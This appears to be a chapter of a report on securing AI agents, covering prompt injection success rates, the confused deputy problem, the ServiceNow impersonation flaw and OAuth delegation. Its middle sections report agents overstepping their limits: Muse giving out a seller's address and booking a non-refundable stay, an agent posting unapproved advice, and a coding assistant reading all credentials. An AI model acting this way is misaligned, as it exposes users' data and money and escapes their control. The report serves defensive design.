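*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was working on an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that it would read. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded overall. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

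Dziemian and colleagues describe these results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely know as much. But other features of the competition lowered the success rates. In most scenarios, a harmful action didn't count if the agent's final reply showed any sign of the attack. The rates also include attempts by inexperienced participants and people trying out ideas. A skilled attacker with the same information might well succeed more than 3 per cent of the time.

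Attack success rates also depend heavily on the agent's setting. VentureBeat reports test results that Anthropic published in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

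The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the 17.8 per cent rate for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed well before the 200th. The measured rate is lower, which suggests that some test cases resist no matter how often the attacker tries, while others fail quickly. An attacker who can choose among many agents and tasks would look for the vulnerable ones.

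Newer models resist these attacks better, at least in coding. Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41 per cent for attacks that adapt to the model's responses, taken from the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09 per cent. Anthropic also states that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

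Comparisons between developers are less reliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, planted text in 85 recorded agent tasks. The report advises caution in comparing models, partly because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. Shade's attacks may therefore work less well on other models even if those models are no more secure.

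The owners of the expenses service can't safely rely on the best of these figures, because they may not know which model the manager's agent uses, or whether it operates the web application through a browser or calls the service directly. Both can change without any change to the service, so the owners have to assume that an injected instruction will sometimes reach it as a valid request.

### Capabilities when hostile text picks the object

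Hardy's solution relied on the compiler's programmers having fixed the purpose of each request in advance. They had written one piece of code to record statistics and another to write debugging output, but the compiler had no way to express which purpose a request served. In an agent, the model chooses what to do from text that includes the receipt, so the outsider can influence the purpose itself.

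Capabilities don't solve the confused deputy problem if the agent holds all of them while it reads hostile text. Suppose the expenses service replaced its permission checks with capabilities, and the manager gave her agent one for each of her four operations. The text in the twelfth receipt could still lead the agent to use the capability for her bank account. The request would carry the specific right it relied on, as Hardy wanted, so the service would have no reason to refuse it.

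Capabilities do help if someone chooses which ones to give the agent before it reads the receipts. For this task, the agent needs only permission to read the manager's earlier claims and to submit twelve new ones in her name. Without a capability for the bank account, the agent can't carry out an instruction to change that account. Bishop Fox recommends a rougher version, in which companies give each agent only the tools for its task, and cautions that no such measure is perfect.

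The same approach would have worked in the GitHub demonstration. The user's request named the public repository, so an agent with access to only that repository could have completed it and would have had no private data to leak.

Capabilities wouldn't have worked as well against EchoLeak. An employee who asks Copilot a question usually doesn't know which emails or files contain the answer, so Copilot needs broad read access to find them. Capabilities could have helped more with stopping the data from leaving. The browser fetched the image using a general permission to contact certain addresses, which is a form of ambient authority, and nobody had to approve that particular request.

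Adding capabilities to existing services may also be harder than it sounds. Hardy warns that in some systems that combined them with traditional access checks, the disadvantages of both outweighed the advantages. A company whose services identify every claim by number would have to change those services, the web application and the agent together to get the full benefit.

In the hardest cases, the harmful action uses a permission that the task needs. Dziemian and colleagues designed their scenarios this way. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and text in a fake marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent that manages a mailbox may well need permission to mark messages as read.

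The manager could have the same problem if she asked her agent to approve every claim from her team that had a valid receipt. The agent would need the right to approve any claim in the queue, because it couldn't know which ones qualified until it had read the receipts. An employee could then put text in a receipt that leads the agent to approve a claim it should have rejected. A capability for that claim would correctly identify it and grant the right to approve it, but wouldn't show whether the claim deserved approval. Defences that track where information came from are meant to address this by restricting what untrusted text can influence, but they don't help when the agent misjudges an honest receipt.

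## Agents that exceed the user's wishes with no attacker involved

An agent can do something its user doesn't want even when everything it reads is honest. Suppose the manager asks her agent to file twelve genuine receipts, and the agent finds a notice in her mailbox that her last reimbursement bounced. To make sure the new claims get paid, it searches her older emails, finds an account number that belongs to her landlord, and changes her bank details to that account. The expenses service receives the same request as it would if an attacker had planted text to cause the change.

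In this example the agent had permission to change the account, but the manager never meant it to use that permission. A service may let an agent do more than the user had in mind when she granted access, and usually nobody writes down what she intended. Several disputes over Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, are about this difference.

### A keyboard sale on Facebook Marketplace

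Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to sell a keyboard he had listed for a low price and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account. Robb learned of all this only when Muse told him late that night.

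The times come from Muse's own summary, which Robb posted as a screenshot, so they are less reliable than a server log would be. But Robb and Meta have not disputed the main events, though they have argued about permission.

The harm was fairly small. The buyer had driven half an hour for nothing, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, and a stranger now knew where Robb lived, though his building has security. Robb points out in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) that the outcome could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the house of someone more vulnerable.

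EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had asked Muse to handle inquiries about the keyboard and had given it his building's address as the pickup location. He had also chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply without asking him each time. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

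David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first responded that in similar reported cases Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted at the time that neither account settled whether Muse had overstepped. Meta later reviewed the incident and found "no breach of privacy controls", though Robb says the company intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

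Meta and Robb can both be right, because Meta's finding is about what Muse was permitted to do and Robb's complaint is about what he meant to permit. Robb allowed Muse to send messages and gave it the address, and Muse sent messages that contained it. Sharing the address wasn't clearly against his wishes, since buyers would eventually need it for pickup. But he hadn't foreseen that Muse would share it before he had agreed to a sale or a time.

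Accepting the offer is harder to justify. Permission to answer questions about a keyboard doesn't seem to include permission to sell it. But people make deals by message on Marketplace, so an agent that can send any message can in practice accept any offer. Approving a claim in the expenses service has one effect, whereas a message can disclose an address, agree to a sale or tell a buyer that someone is home. EconoTimes reports that Meta describes separate checks for some steps, including sending email and making purchases. However, the standing permission already covered Marketplace replies.

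For another item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Robb had given that minimum as a number, so the permission could not be read to allow this. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment.

### Muse and messages on Signal

In November, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done that they didn't want. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she was sure she hadn't given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones, the alerts apps display when a message arrives.

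Reuters tried to reproduce the access with staff from Signal and the non-profit AI Now Institute. Meta provides a "Connector" tool for linking apps to Muse, but Muse read the Signal messages without it. On an Android phone, it used its permission to read notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. Constantin (2026) adds in *An extreme privacy violation* that the same requests failed on an iPhone. The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so their results confirm that it had the access but not that it would use it unprompted. The evidence for unprompted use is the employee's post.

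Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, reports that the company also said Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and Mac users must grant accessibility and screen recording permissions, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

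This is hard to reconcile with the colleague's claim that Muse had the permission by default. Meta says employees use different versions of Muse from the public, which could explain the discrepancy. People may also agree to notification access while setting up the app without realising that notifications can contain the text of private messages. In that case the employee did grant the permission, but she is still right that she never meant to give Muse access to her Signal messages.

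Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, had a similar dispute with Meta in September. He reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, although he had not given it that access. A Meta spokesman replied that the integration was "entirely opt-in" and required both full disk access and a Messages connector. Aten said he had granted neither. The later Reuters tests may explain how both statements could be true, since Muse read Signal on a Mac without a connector. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over how agents use their data.

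### Bank balances and a booking

Another Meta employee was using Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing when it added a line with the balances of two bank accounts, $2,722.58 and $5,899.57. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse and was afraid it was sending him someone else's details.

A member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave colleagues a different explanation, saying that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions and that it seemed to be making up messages in response, often about money or safety. Ma describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations. Paul more cautiously attributes that explanation to Meta, which applied it to "many" of the messages, and adds that Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real.

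If Muse invented the balances, it used nobody's access rights, and the incident is an ordinary case of a model making things up. If the balances were real, one person's financial data reached another person without either's permission. That would be an access control failure more serious than anything in Robb's case.

Constantin also reports a post from an employee whose Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. How far this departed from the employee's wishes depends on what they had asked Muse to do. Booking goes too far when the user is only looking at options, but a user who asks for a complete trip may have wanted only a chance to confirm the last step. Someone has to pay for the stay in either case, and Paul notes that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

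Some companies have responded by banning agents. Ma reports that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site, and that the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase said the bank won't let agents access customers' accounts and act for them. A ban blocks the purchases customers want as well as those they don't. Similarly, if an expenses service banned agents, the manager would have to file her twelve receipts herself. A ban also works only if the company can recognise an agent using a customer's login.

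### Advice on an internal forum at Meta

In March 2026, six months before Muse's launch, a different agent played a part in exposing data inside Meta. The Information reported that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

The answer was inaccurate. An employee followed it and gave other employees access to sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to that account, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident but maintained that "no user data was mishandled", which is consistent with the exposure if none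 of the employees who gained access misused the data.

Accounts differ in how much of the incident they attribute to the agent. The Information describes a "rogue AI agent" that triggered the alert by acting without approval. ITPro's headline attributes the incident to the engineer's trust in the advice, and the article cites Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that the agent needed no privileged access because a person acted on its output.

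ITPro's emphasis fits the reported events better. The agent's only reported action without approval was to post on a forum, whereas "rogue" suggests that it opened up the data itself. It evidently had permission to post there, though the engineer had meant it only to do the analysis. The employee who followed the advice then made the change that exposed the data. People often post wrong answers on company forums, and one from a colleague could have had the same result.

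The agent's role still matters because the engineer lost the chance to read the answer first. An experienced engineer might have noticed the error or at least warned the colleague that the answer came from an agent and needed checking.

### A coding assistant that read too many settings

Coding agents can exceed their users' wishes without calling any company service. Udinmwen (2026), in *I leaked secrets*, reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs use and often include credentials. This leaked live passwords, including some for the production systems a business runs on, as well as tokens for human resources systems. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

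The evidence here is weaker than in the other cases because the story rests on the assistant's own account of its mistake. When a user asks an agent to explain a mistake, the model generates a plausible explanation, which may be wrong about what happened and is even less reliable about why. TechRadar, which published the story, tags it with a product from the security company NordLayer, so a vendor with a commercial interest may have supplied the case.

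The mechanism is still plausible. A coding assistant usually runs with the permissions of the developer using it, so it can read the settings on that developer's machine. This developer presumably meant the assistant to read only one file. Even a company that keeps the agent's own credentials away from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, may have passwords in the files the agent reads for its work.

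### How often agents do this

Few figures exist on how often agents exceed users' wishes, and most come from companies with an interest in the answer. ITPro cites SailPoint research in which 39 per cent of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorized systems, and 33 per cent said that agents had accessed inappropriate data. SailPoint sells identity and access management software, so it gains from concern about such access. The percentages also count respondents rather than tasks, so they don't show how often each company's agents went wrong.

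"Unauthorized" is also ambiguous in such a survey. It may mean that an agent entered a system it had no right to access, which stricter checks could prevent, or that the agent had the right to access the system but nobody wanted it to do so.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The cases can show what kinds of damage agents do, but not how often, because nobody counts the tasks that went as the user intended. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, but a collection from a neutral source couldn't give a rate either.

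### What the receiving systems could see

Engineers who doubt that public-endpoint defences are enough often argue that in cases like these the service allows the call because the user and token are valid and the operation is permitted. The table shows whether that argument holds in these cases, assuming the reports are accurate and each system worked normally.

| Unwanted action | System that received the request | What it could verify | Likely result of ordinary checks |
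|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging the keyboard pickup | Marketplace | Robb's account and his permission for messages | Accept |
| Offering $100 below the minimum | Marketplace | The same, and the minimum if Robb had stored it with the listing | Accept, unless the service enforces minimums |
| Reading a Signal message | The phone's operating system | Muse's permission to read notifications | Accept |
| Booking the Airbnb stay | Airbnb | The customer's login and payment | Accept |
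| Posting on the forum | Meta's internal forum | The right to post | Accept |
| Exposing data after the post | The system that controlled access to the data | The employee's right to make the change | Accept, unless a second person must approve |
| Reading passwords | The developer's computer | The developer's right to read the settings | Accept |

The argument is mostly right about the outcome. If Marketplace had checked the login, the permission for this conversation, the message format and the message rate, "Yep I'm here!" would still have passed. Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, so it may have been able to tell that an agent wrote the message, which an independent service often can't. Even then, nothing in the message showed whether Robb was at home or wanted a visitor.

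The argument fits some of the other cases less well. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but Muse read the message from a notification after the phone had decrypted it for its owner. No service checked a token, and Signal's servers received no request they could have refused. A company can have the same problem if its expenses service emails managers a summary of each claim awaiting approval, because an agent with access to the mailbox can read the summaries without calling the service. Securing the service as strictly as a public endpoint would not prevent this unless its owners also put less in the emails.

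An employee, not an agent, made the change that caused the exposure at Meta, so a rule that applies only to agents would have missed it. Requiring a second person to approve any change that gives more people access to user data would have been more likely to prevent it, whether the employee was following a suggestion from an agent or a colleague or had made the mistake alone. Similarly, the harm from a leaked password comes later, when someone logs in with it and the service accepts the login as valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce that risk no matter how the leak happened.

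If the bank balances were real, ordinary defences might have helped. A bank that checks which accounts each user may see wouldn't give one customer's balance to another. But if Muse fetched each balance properly for its owner and then mixed up two users' conversations, the bank would have received only valid requests, and the fault would lie in how Meta keeps users' conversations separate.

Marketplace could guard against errors like the $100 one if sellers stored their minimum price with the listing and accepted offers through a dedicated operation, because it could then refuse any offer below the minimum. This rule is much harder to enforce when an agent agrees to a price in free text. A service can also ask the user to confirm an action, but it has to ask at the right moment. Or it can compare each call with the task she set, but only if someone has recorded what she wanted.

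The expenses service could block the change to the landlord's account by accepting only bank accounts in the employee's own name. The same rule could apply to people and agents, because paying the manager's reimbursements to her landlord would be a mistake whoever requested it. But if the agent had instead found the number of an old savings account of hers, the service would accept the change because the name matched, even if she had stopped using that account years ago.

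## Whose identity reaches the service

The expenses service can treat the manager's agent more strictly than the manager only if it can tell the two apart. That depends on the credentials that arrive with each request. Companies mostly use one of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What arrives | What the service can check | What the log shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The agent's own credential | The agent's rights | The agent | Every user gets the agent's full rights |
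| Replayed session or token | The user's credential | The user's rights | The user | The agent passes for the user |
| Named user | The calling program's credential and an unproven user ID | The program's rights, and those of whoever it names | Both, though the user may be wrong | The caller can name anyone |
| Delegation | Signed evidence of both identities | The rights of both | Both | The evidence is valid even for calls the user didn't want |

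A shared service account belongs to a program, not a person. The program often identifies itself with an API key, a fixed secret sent with every request. A shared account suits an agent that doesn't act for a particular user, such as one that compiles a monthly spending report. But if the agent serves individual employees, the service can't check an employee's rights, because the request identifies only the program. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because anyone with a copy can use them, they usually stay valid for a long time, and they are hard to replace.

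The arrangement nevertheless seems common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as identities in their own right. The figures count organisations, so they don't show how many agent calls arrive this way.

In the second arrangement, the agent uses the manager's own session, for example through a browser where she has logged in, or sends a token that identifies only her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. The agent has the manager's rights within a defined context, where it is "indistinguishable" from her. The token can still limit the agent by covering only some operations, expiring quickly or working only once.

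Impersonation is safer than a shared account in one respect, because the service's existing per-user checks still work. But the company can't set stricter rules for the agent, and it can't end the agent's session without ending the user's. If someone later disputes a request, the company can't tell from the service's log whether the user or the agent made it.

A caller can authenticate itself and simply name the user, sending a user ID or email address but no proof that the user is involved. Some companies' small services already pass plain user IDs to each other this way. An agent adds a new risk, because if the model fills in the user ID as a tool-call argument, text in a receipt it reads could lead it to enter someone else's. The agent program can take the ID from the login session instead, but the service can't check that it did.

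With delegation, the request carries evidence that a particular agent is acting for a particular user. The evidence comes from a party the service trusts, usually the company's authorization server. The company can then withdraw the agent's access without affecting the user's.

### A service that accepted an email address as proof

A flaw in software from ServiceNow, whose cloud platform many companies use for IT support and other internal work, shows how badly naming the user can fail. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, and named it BodySnatcher.

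Employees can also use ServiceNow's chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. When a message arrives this way, ServiceNow has to identify the program that sent it and the employee who wrote it. The program proves its identity with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow then links the writer to an employee's account.

When ServiceNow extended this system to AI agents, it made both steps too weak. It gave every customer the same secret, so anyone who learned it could pose as a trusted program at any company with the feature switched on. The linking step required only an email address, so an outsider could then act as any employee, including an administrator, without a password or the second login check that many companies require.

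According to AppOmni, this would have done little harm by itself, because replies went to an address the outsider didn't control. The main danger was a fraudulent message to support staff in an administrator's name. But Costello found that the same interface could start AI agents, including ones that nobody had connected to a chat channel. ServiceNow supplied one example agent that could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, Costello used that agent to create an account with full administrator rights.

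The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but another message in the administrator's name was enough to confirm. To guard against this, Kasselman and colleagues don't count a confirmation in the agent's own interface as authorization. They require the agent to obtain the user's approval through the authorization server.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent, and it emailed customers about the flaw. Cloud customers didn't need to do anything more, but those who ran the software themselves had to update it. Willing (2026) covered the disclosure on 14 January in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports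 that nobody had seen the flaw exploited. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* also lists exploitation as "none".

AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, a description that benefits AppOmni because it sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. The attack also didn't require deceiving a language model, since the agent did what its apparent user asked. AppOmni says a second login check during account linking would have stopped the attack before it reached the agent. The case therefore supports authenticating callers of these services as strictly as callers of a public endpoint. The agent's broad privileges determined how much damage a false identity could do, and the vulnerability record classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

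### Token exchange step by step

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular call. Suppose the manager has logged in to the program that runs her agent, which now holds a token representing her. The agent needs a different token for the expenses service, and obtains it like this:

1. The agent sends two tokens to the authorization server. The subject token represents the manager, and the actor token represents the agent. The agent also specifies the audience, meaning the service where it wants to use the new token, and can list the scopes it wants.
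2. The authorization server authenticates the agent. If it skipped this check, anyone who stole a token could trade it for others.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager. Her token may include a statement called "may_act" that names the agent. The server can also apply the company's own policy.
4. The server issues a new token with a limited lifetime, which in one of the standard's examples is a single minute.
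5. The agent program attaches the new token to its call. The expenses service verifies the signature, the audience and the expiry time, then reads who the user and the agent are.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "expenses-service",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "sub": "manager",
  "scope": "read_claims submit_claims",
  "act": { "sub": "receipt-agent" }
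}
```

Each line is a claim, or statement about the token. The first three give the issuer, the audience and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The "sub" (subject) claim names the manager as the user, and the "act" (actor) claim names the agent acting for her. The agent can't change any of this without invalidating the signature.

If the agent sends no actor token, the server can't issue a delegation token. It can issue an impersonation token, which names the manager in "sub" and has no "act" claim. Even if the agent sends an actor token, the standard doesn't require the server to name both the manager and the agent in the new token. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have agents that impersonate their users.

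Delegation can also happen without token exchange. In the ordinary OAuth process, the manager approves the agent's access and the agent receives a token directly. Kasselman and colleagues put the manager in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", a claim that identifies the program that requested the token. They require the service to use both when deciding whether to allow a call. An older service may read only "sub" and therefore treat the agent as the manager, even though the token names both.

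### A second hop to the payments service

Suppose the expenses service pays small claims at once by calling a payments service. It shouldn't forward the agent's token, which the authorization server issued for a different audience. Instead, it exchanges that token for a new one, using its own credential as the actor token:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "exp": 1796472000,
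  "sub": "manager",
  "scope": "pay_claim",
  "act": {
    "sub": "expenses-service",
    "act": { "sub": "receipt-agent" }
  }
}
```

The manager is still the subject. The outer "act" claim names the current actor, now the expenses service, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. The payments service can log the whole chain.

The payments service must not base its decision on the whole chain of actors, though. Jones and colleagues' rules allow access decisions to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, with earlier actors included for information. The service therefore can't use the inner claim to hold back payments that an agent started while making others immediately.

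The authorization server can still draw that distinction. When the expenses service requests the exchange, the token it submits identifies the agent as the current actor, so the server can refuse the request or issue a token with narrower rights. A company that wants stricter treatment of agents to apply at the second hop should put the rule in the authorization server, or in the expenses service before it makes the call.

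Companies may also build these chains differently from one another. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain over several exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service may see.

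Withdrawing access can also be slow. The standard doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if the company revokes the agent's token, the payments token may remain valid until it expires. This hardly matters if the token lasts a minute, but an hour is long enough to pay many claims.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for use within a service that consists of many small programs. Each token carries the user's identity and details of one transaction, such as the amount, so someone who steals it can't raise the amount or use it for another payment. These tokens could replace the plain user IDs that such programs often pass to each other.

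### The intersection of the user's rights and the agent's

If the service can verify both the user's identity and the agent's, it can limit the agent to actions that both are authorized to take.

Suppose the company lets its receipt agent read and submit claims for any employee, but never approve claims or change bank accounts. Call the manager's rights *U* and the agent's *A*:

- *U* = {read team's claims, submit own claims, approve team's claims, change own bank account}
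- *A* = {read any claim, submit any claim}
- *U* ∩ *A* = {read team's claims, submit own claims}

Each entry covers a group of permitted actions, so the overlap between "read any claim" and "read team's claims" is "read team's claims". Because of the manager's limits, the agent can't read other departments' claims while working for her, though it may read them when it works for those departments' managers. The agent's own permissions don't cover her bank account, so a planted instruction to change the account would fail.

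The service needs both identities to calculate this intersection. With a shared account, it can apply only the agent's rights, *A*, and with a replayed session, only the user's rights, *U*. If the caller names the user without proof, the service can calculate the intersection but may use the wrong person's rights.

A service still has to look up the user's rights when a token contains scopes. *Overlaying Governance* explains that scopes limit what an application may do for the user, while the service must decide what the user herself may do. If the expenses service treated the "submit_claims" scope as sufficient, the agent could submit claims in anyone's name.

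The rule also protects less as the agent's own rights grow. If the company replaces the receipt agent with a general assistant that may perform all four operations for anyone, then *U* ∩ *A* = *U*. The assistant can do everything the manager can, just as if it were impersonating her, although the log still distinguishes them. General assistants tend to end up with such broad rights because each new task requires additional ones.

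The usual remedy is to add a third set, *D*, for what the manager delegated this time. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires that no one in a delegation chain delegate more authority than they hold. *Overlaying Governance* proposes that the service check every action against the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it at that moment. For the twelve receipts, the manager could set *D* = {read own claims, submit own claims}. If her team's claims include her own, *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *D* leaves the assistant with only those two rights. How precisely a token can express *D* depends on the scopes the service offers.

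An agent that serves several people at once is harder to fit into this scheme. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that no popular protocol supports such agents. Suppose the manager and a member of her team share a chat channel with an assistant. If the service allows only what both of them are permitted to do, the assistant can't look up the manager's own claims even when she asks. If it uses the rights of whoever asked last, the assistant could post her claims where the team member can read them.

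### Research and standards for delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes a scheme with three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third, a delegation token, refers to the first two and specifies what the agent may do and for how long. With all three, a service can verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using.

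The user signs the delegation token herself, whereas in token exchange the authorization server issues it. Her signature would give the service more direct evidence that she agreed, but every user would need a signing key, and someone would have to manage those keys.

South and colleagues also give an example of why a service might benefit from information about an agent's limitations. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it overlooks a specialist's video assessment and makes an incomplete recommendation. If the portal had received this information, it could have sent the video to a person for review.

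Tobin South then became lead editor of *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, published in October 2025. The paper warns that an agent's actions often can't be distinguished from its user's, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, and calls for agents to act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. It finds that existing OAuth standards work well when the agent and the services belong to one organisation and the agent works while the user waits. The expenses example fits both conditions. The standards fall short when agents call other companies' services, keep working long after the user has left, or pass tasks to further agents.

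The paper also notes that agents operating a browser bypass controls designed for APIs, which could affect the expenses service even within one company. If the manager's agent uses the web application in her logged-in browser, the service receives her session cookie but no delegation token. The service's owners can require a delegation token from agents that call the API, but they can't enforce this on browser agents they can't recognise.

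Standards for the harder cases are still unsettled. At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, which he had found using the AI model Claude. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), seven covered the mechanics of delegation. Another participant complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

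Participants also disagreed about how much of OAuth to keep. Fletcher wanted a more capable way to represent agents than "sub" and "act". Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, said OAuth didn't have the right foundation for what was needed. He described early deployments of a different protocol, AAuth. Pieter Kasselman distinguished practical improvements to existing OAuth systems from new infrastructure that could take nearly a decade.

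In May, the IESG, which manages the IETF's standards work, invited comments on a new charter for the group (*WG Review*, 2026). The draft covered new mechanisms for agents that act for users, including agents that work across several organisations.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the authorization request name the specific agent, so that the user would consent to that agent and not to a general application. The draft expired in February 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) has since proposed a more consistent way for tokens to record who is acting for whom.

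The draft by Kasselman and colleagues was adopted, though its supporters had reservations. In the IETF's (2026) minutes of a June discussion, Yaron Sheffer backed adoption but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how its identity standards and OAuth fit together, especially for authorization.

A company with its own agents and services doesn't have to wait for these debates to end. OAuth 2.0 and token exchange are finished standards, and together they cover one agent calling one internal service for one user. Waiting makes more sense for companies that need long chains of agents across several organisations, because an early choice may be incompatible with what the other organisations choose.

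### Whether the user wanted the call

Suppose the company does all of this, and text in the twelfth receipt leads the agent to submit a claim for $900 instead of $90. The token names the manager and the receipt agent, is meant for the expenses service and hasn't expired. The manager and the agent both have permission to submit her claims, and she has delegated that task to the agent, so the service accepts the claim. Delegation establishes only that she allowed the agent to submit claims, not that she wanted this one.

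The authorization server can't put that information in the token, because it issues the token before the agent opens the receipt. If the agent misread a genuine $90 receipt, the error would get through in the same way.

South and colleagues suggest that the delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal. That might help a service detect when an agent whose task is to file receipts asks to approve a claim. It wouldn't help with the $900 claim, since "file twelve receipts" also describes that request. Kasselman and colleagues call the user's task the agent's "mission", and they leave translating a mission into access requests outside the scope of their draft.

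Audit logs have the same gap. Kasselman and colleagues require each log to record at least the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time, along with some details about risk and revoked access. The log doesn't have to include what the user asked the agent to do. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want audit records to link the user's intent to the delegation, the authorization and the resulting action.

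Even without that link, delegation makes the false claim easier to investigate. The log identifies the receipt agent as the submitter, so the company can go straight to the agent's records to look for the text it had read. If the agent had been impersonating the manager, the company would first have to find out whether she had submitted the claim herself.

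## Tool servers and gateways between the agent and the service

The manager's agent often calls the expenses service through a tool server, which turns each tool call into a request that the service understands. Any proof the agent offers about itself and the manager must therefore pass through the tool server intact to reach the service.

### Why the tool server is a deputy

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the usual path for agents that connect through MCP. It runs from the user to an agent program, then to one or more tool servers, and on to databases, outside products or internal services. For the twelve receipts, it would go like this:

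1. The manager asks her agent to file the receipts.
2. For each receipt, the agent program sends the tool server a call to a tool named "submit_claim", with the amount, date and vendor, and an access token.
3. The tool server writes a request to the expenses service and attaches a credential of its own.
4. The service checks that credential, records the claim and replies. The tool server hands the reply back to the agent, where it enters the model's context.

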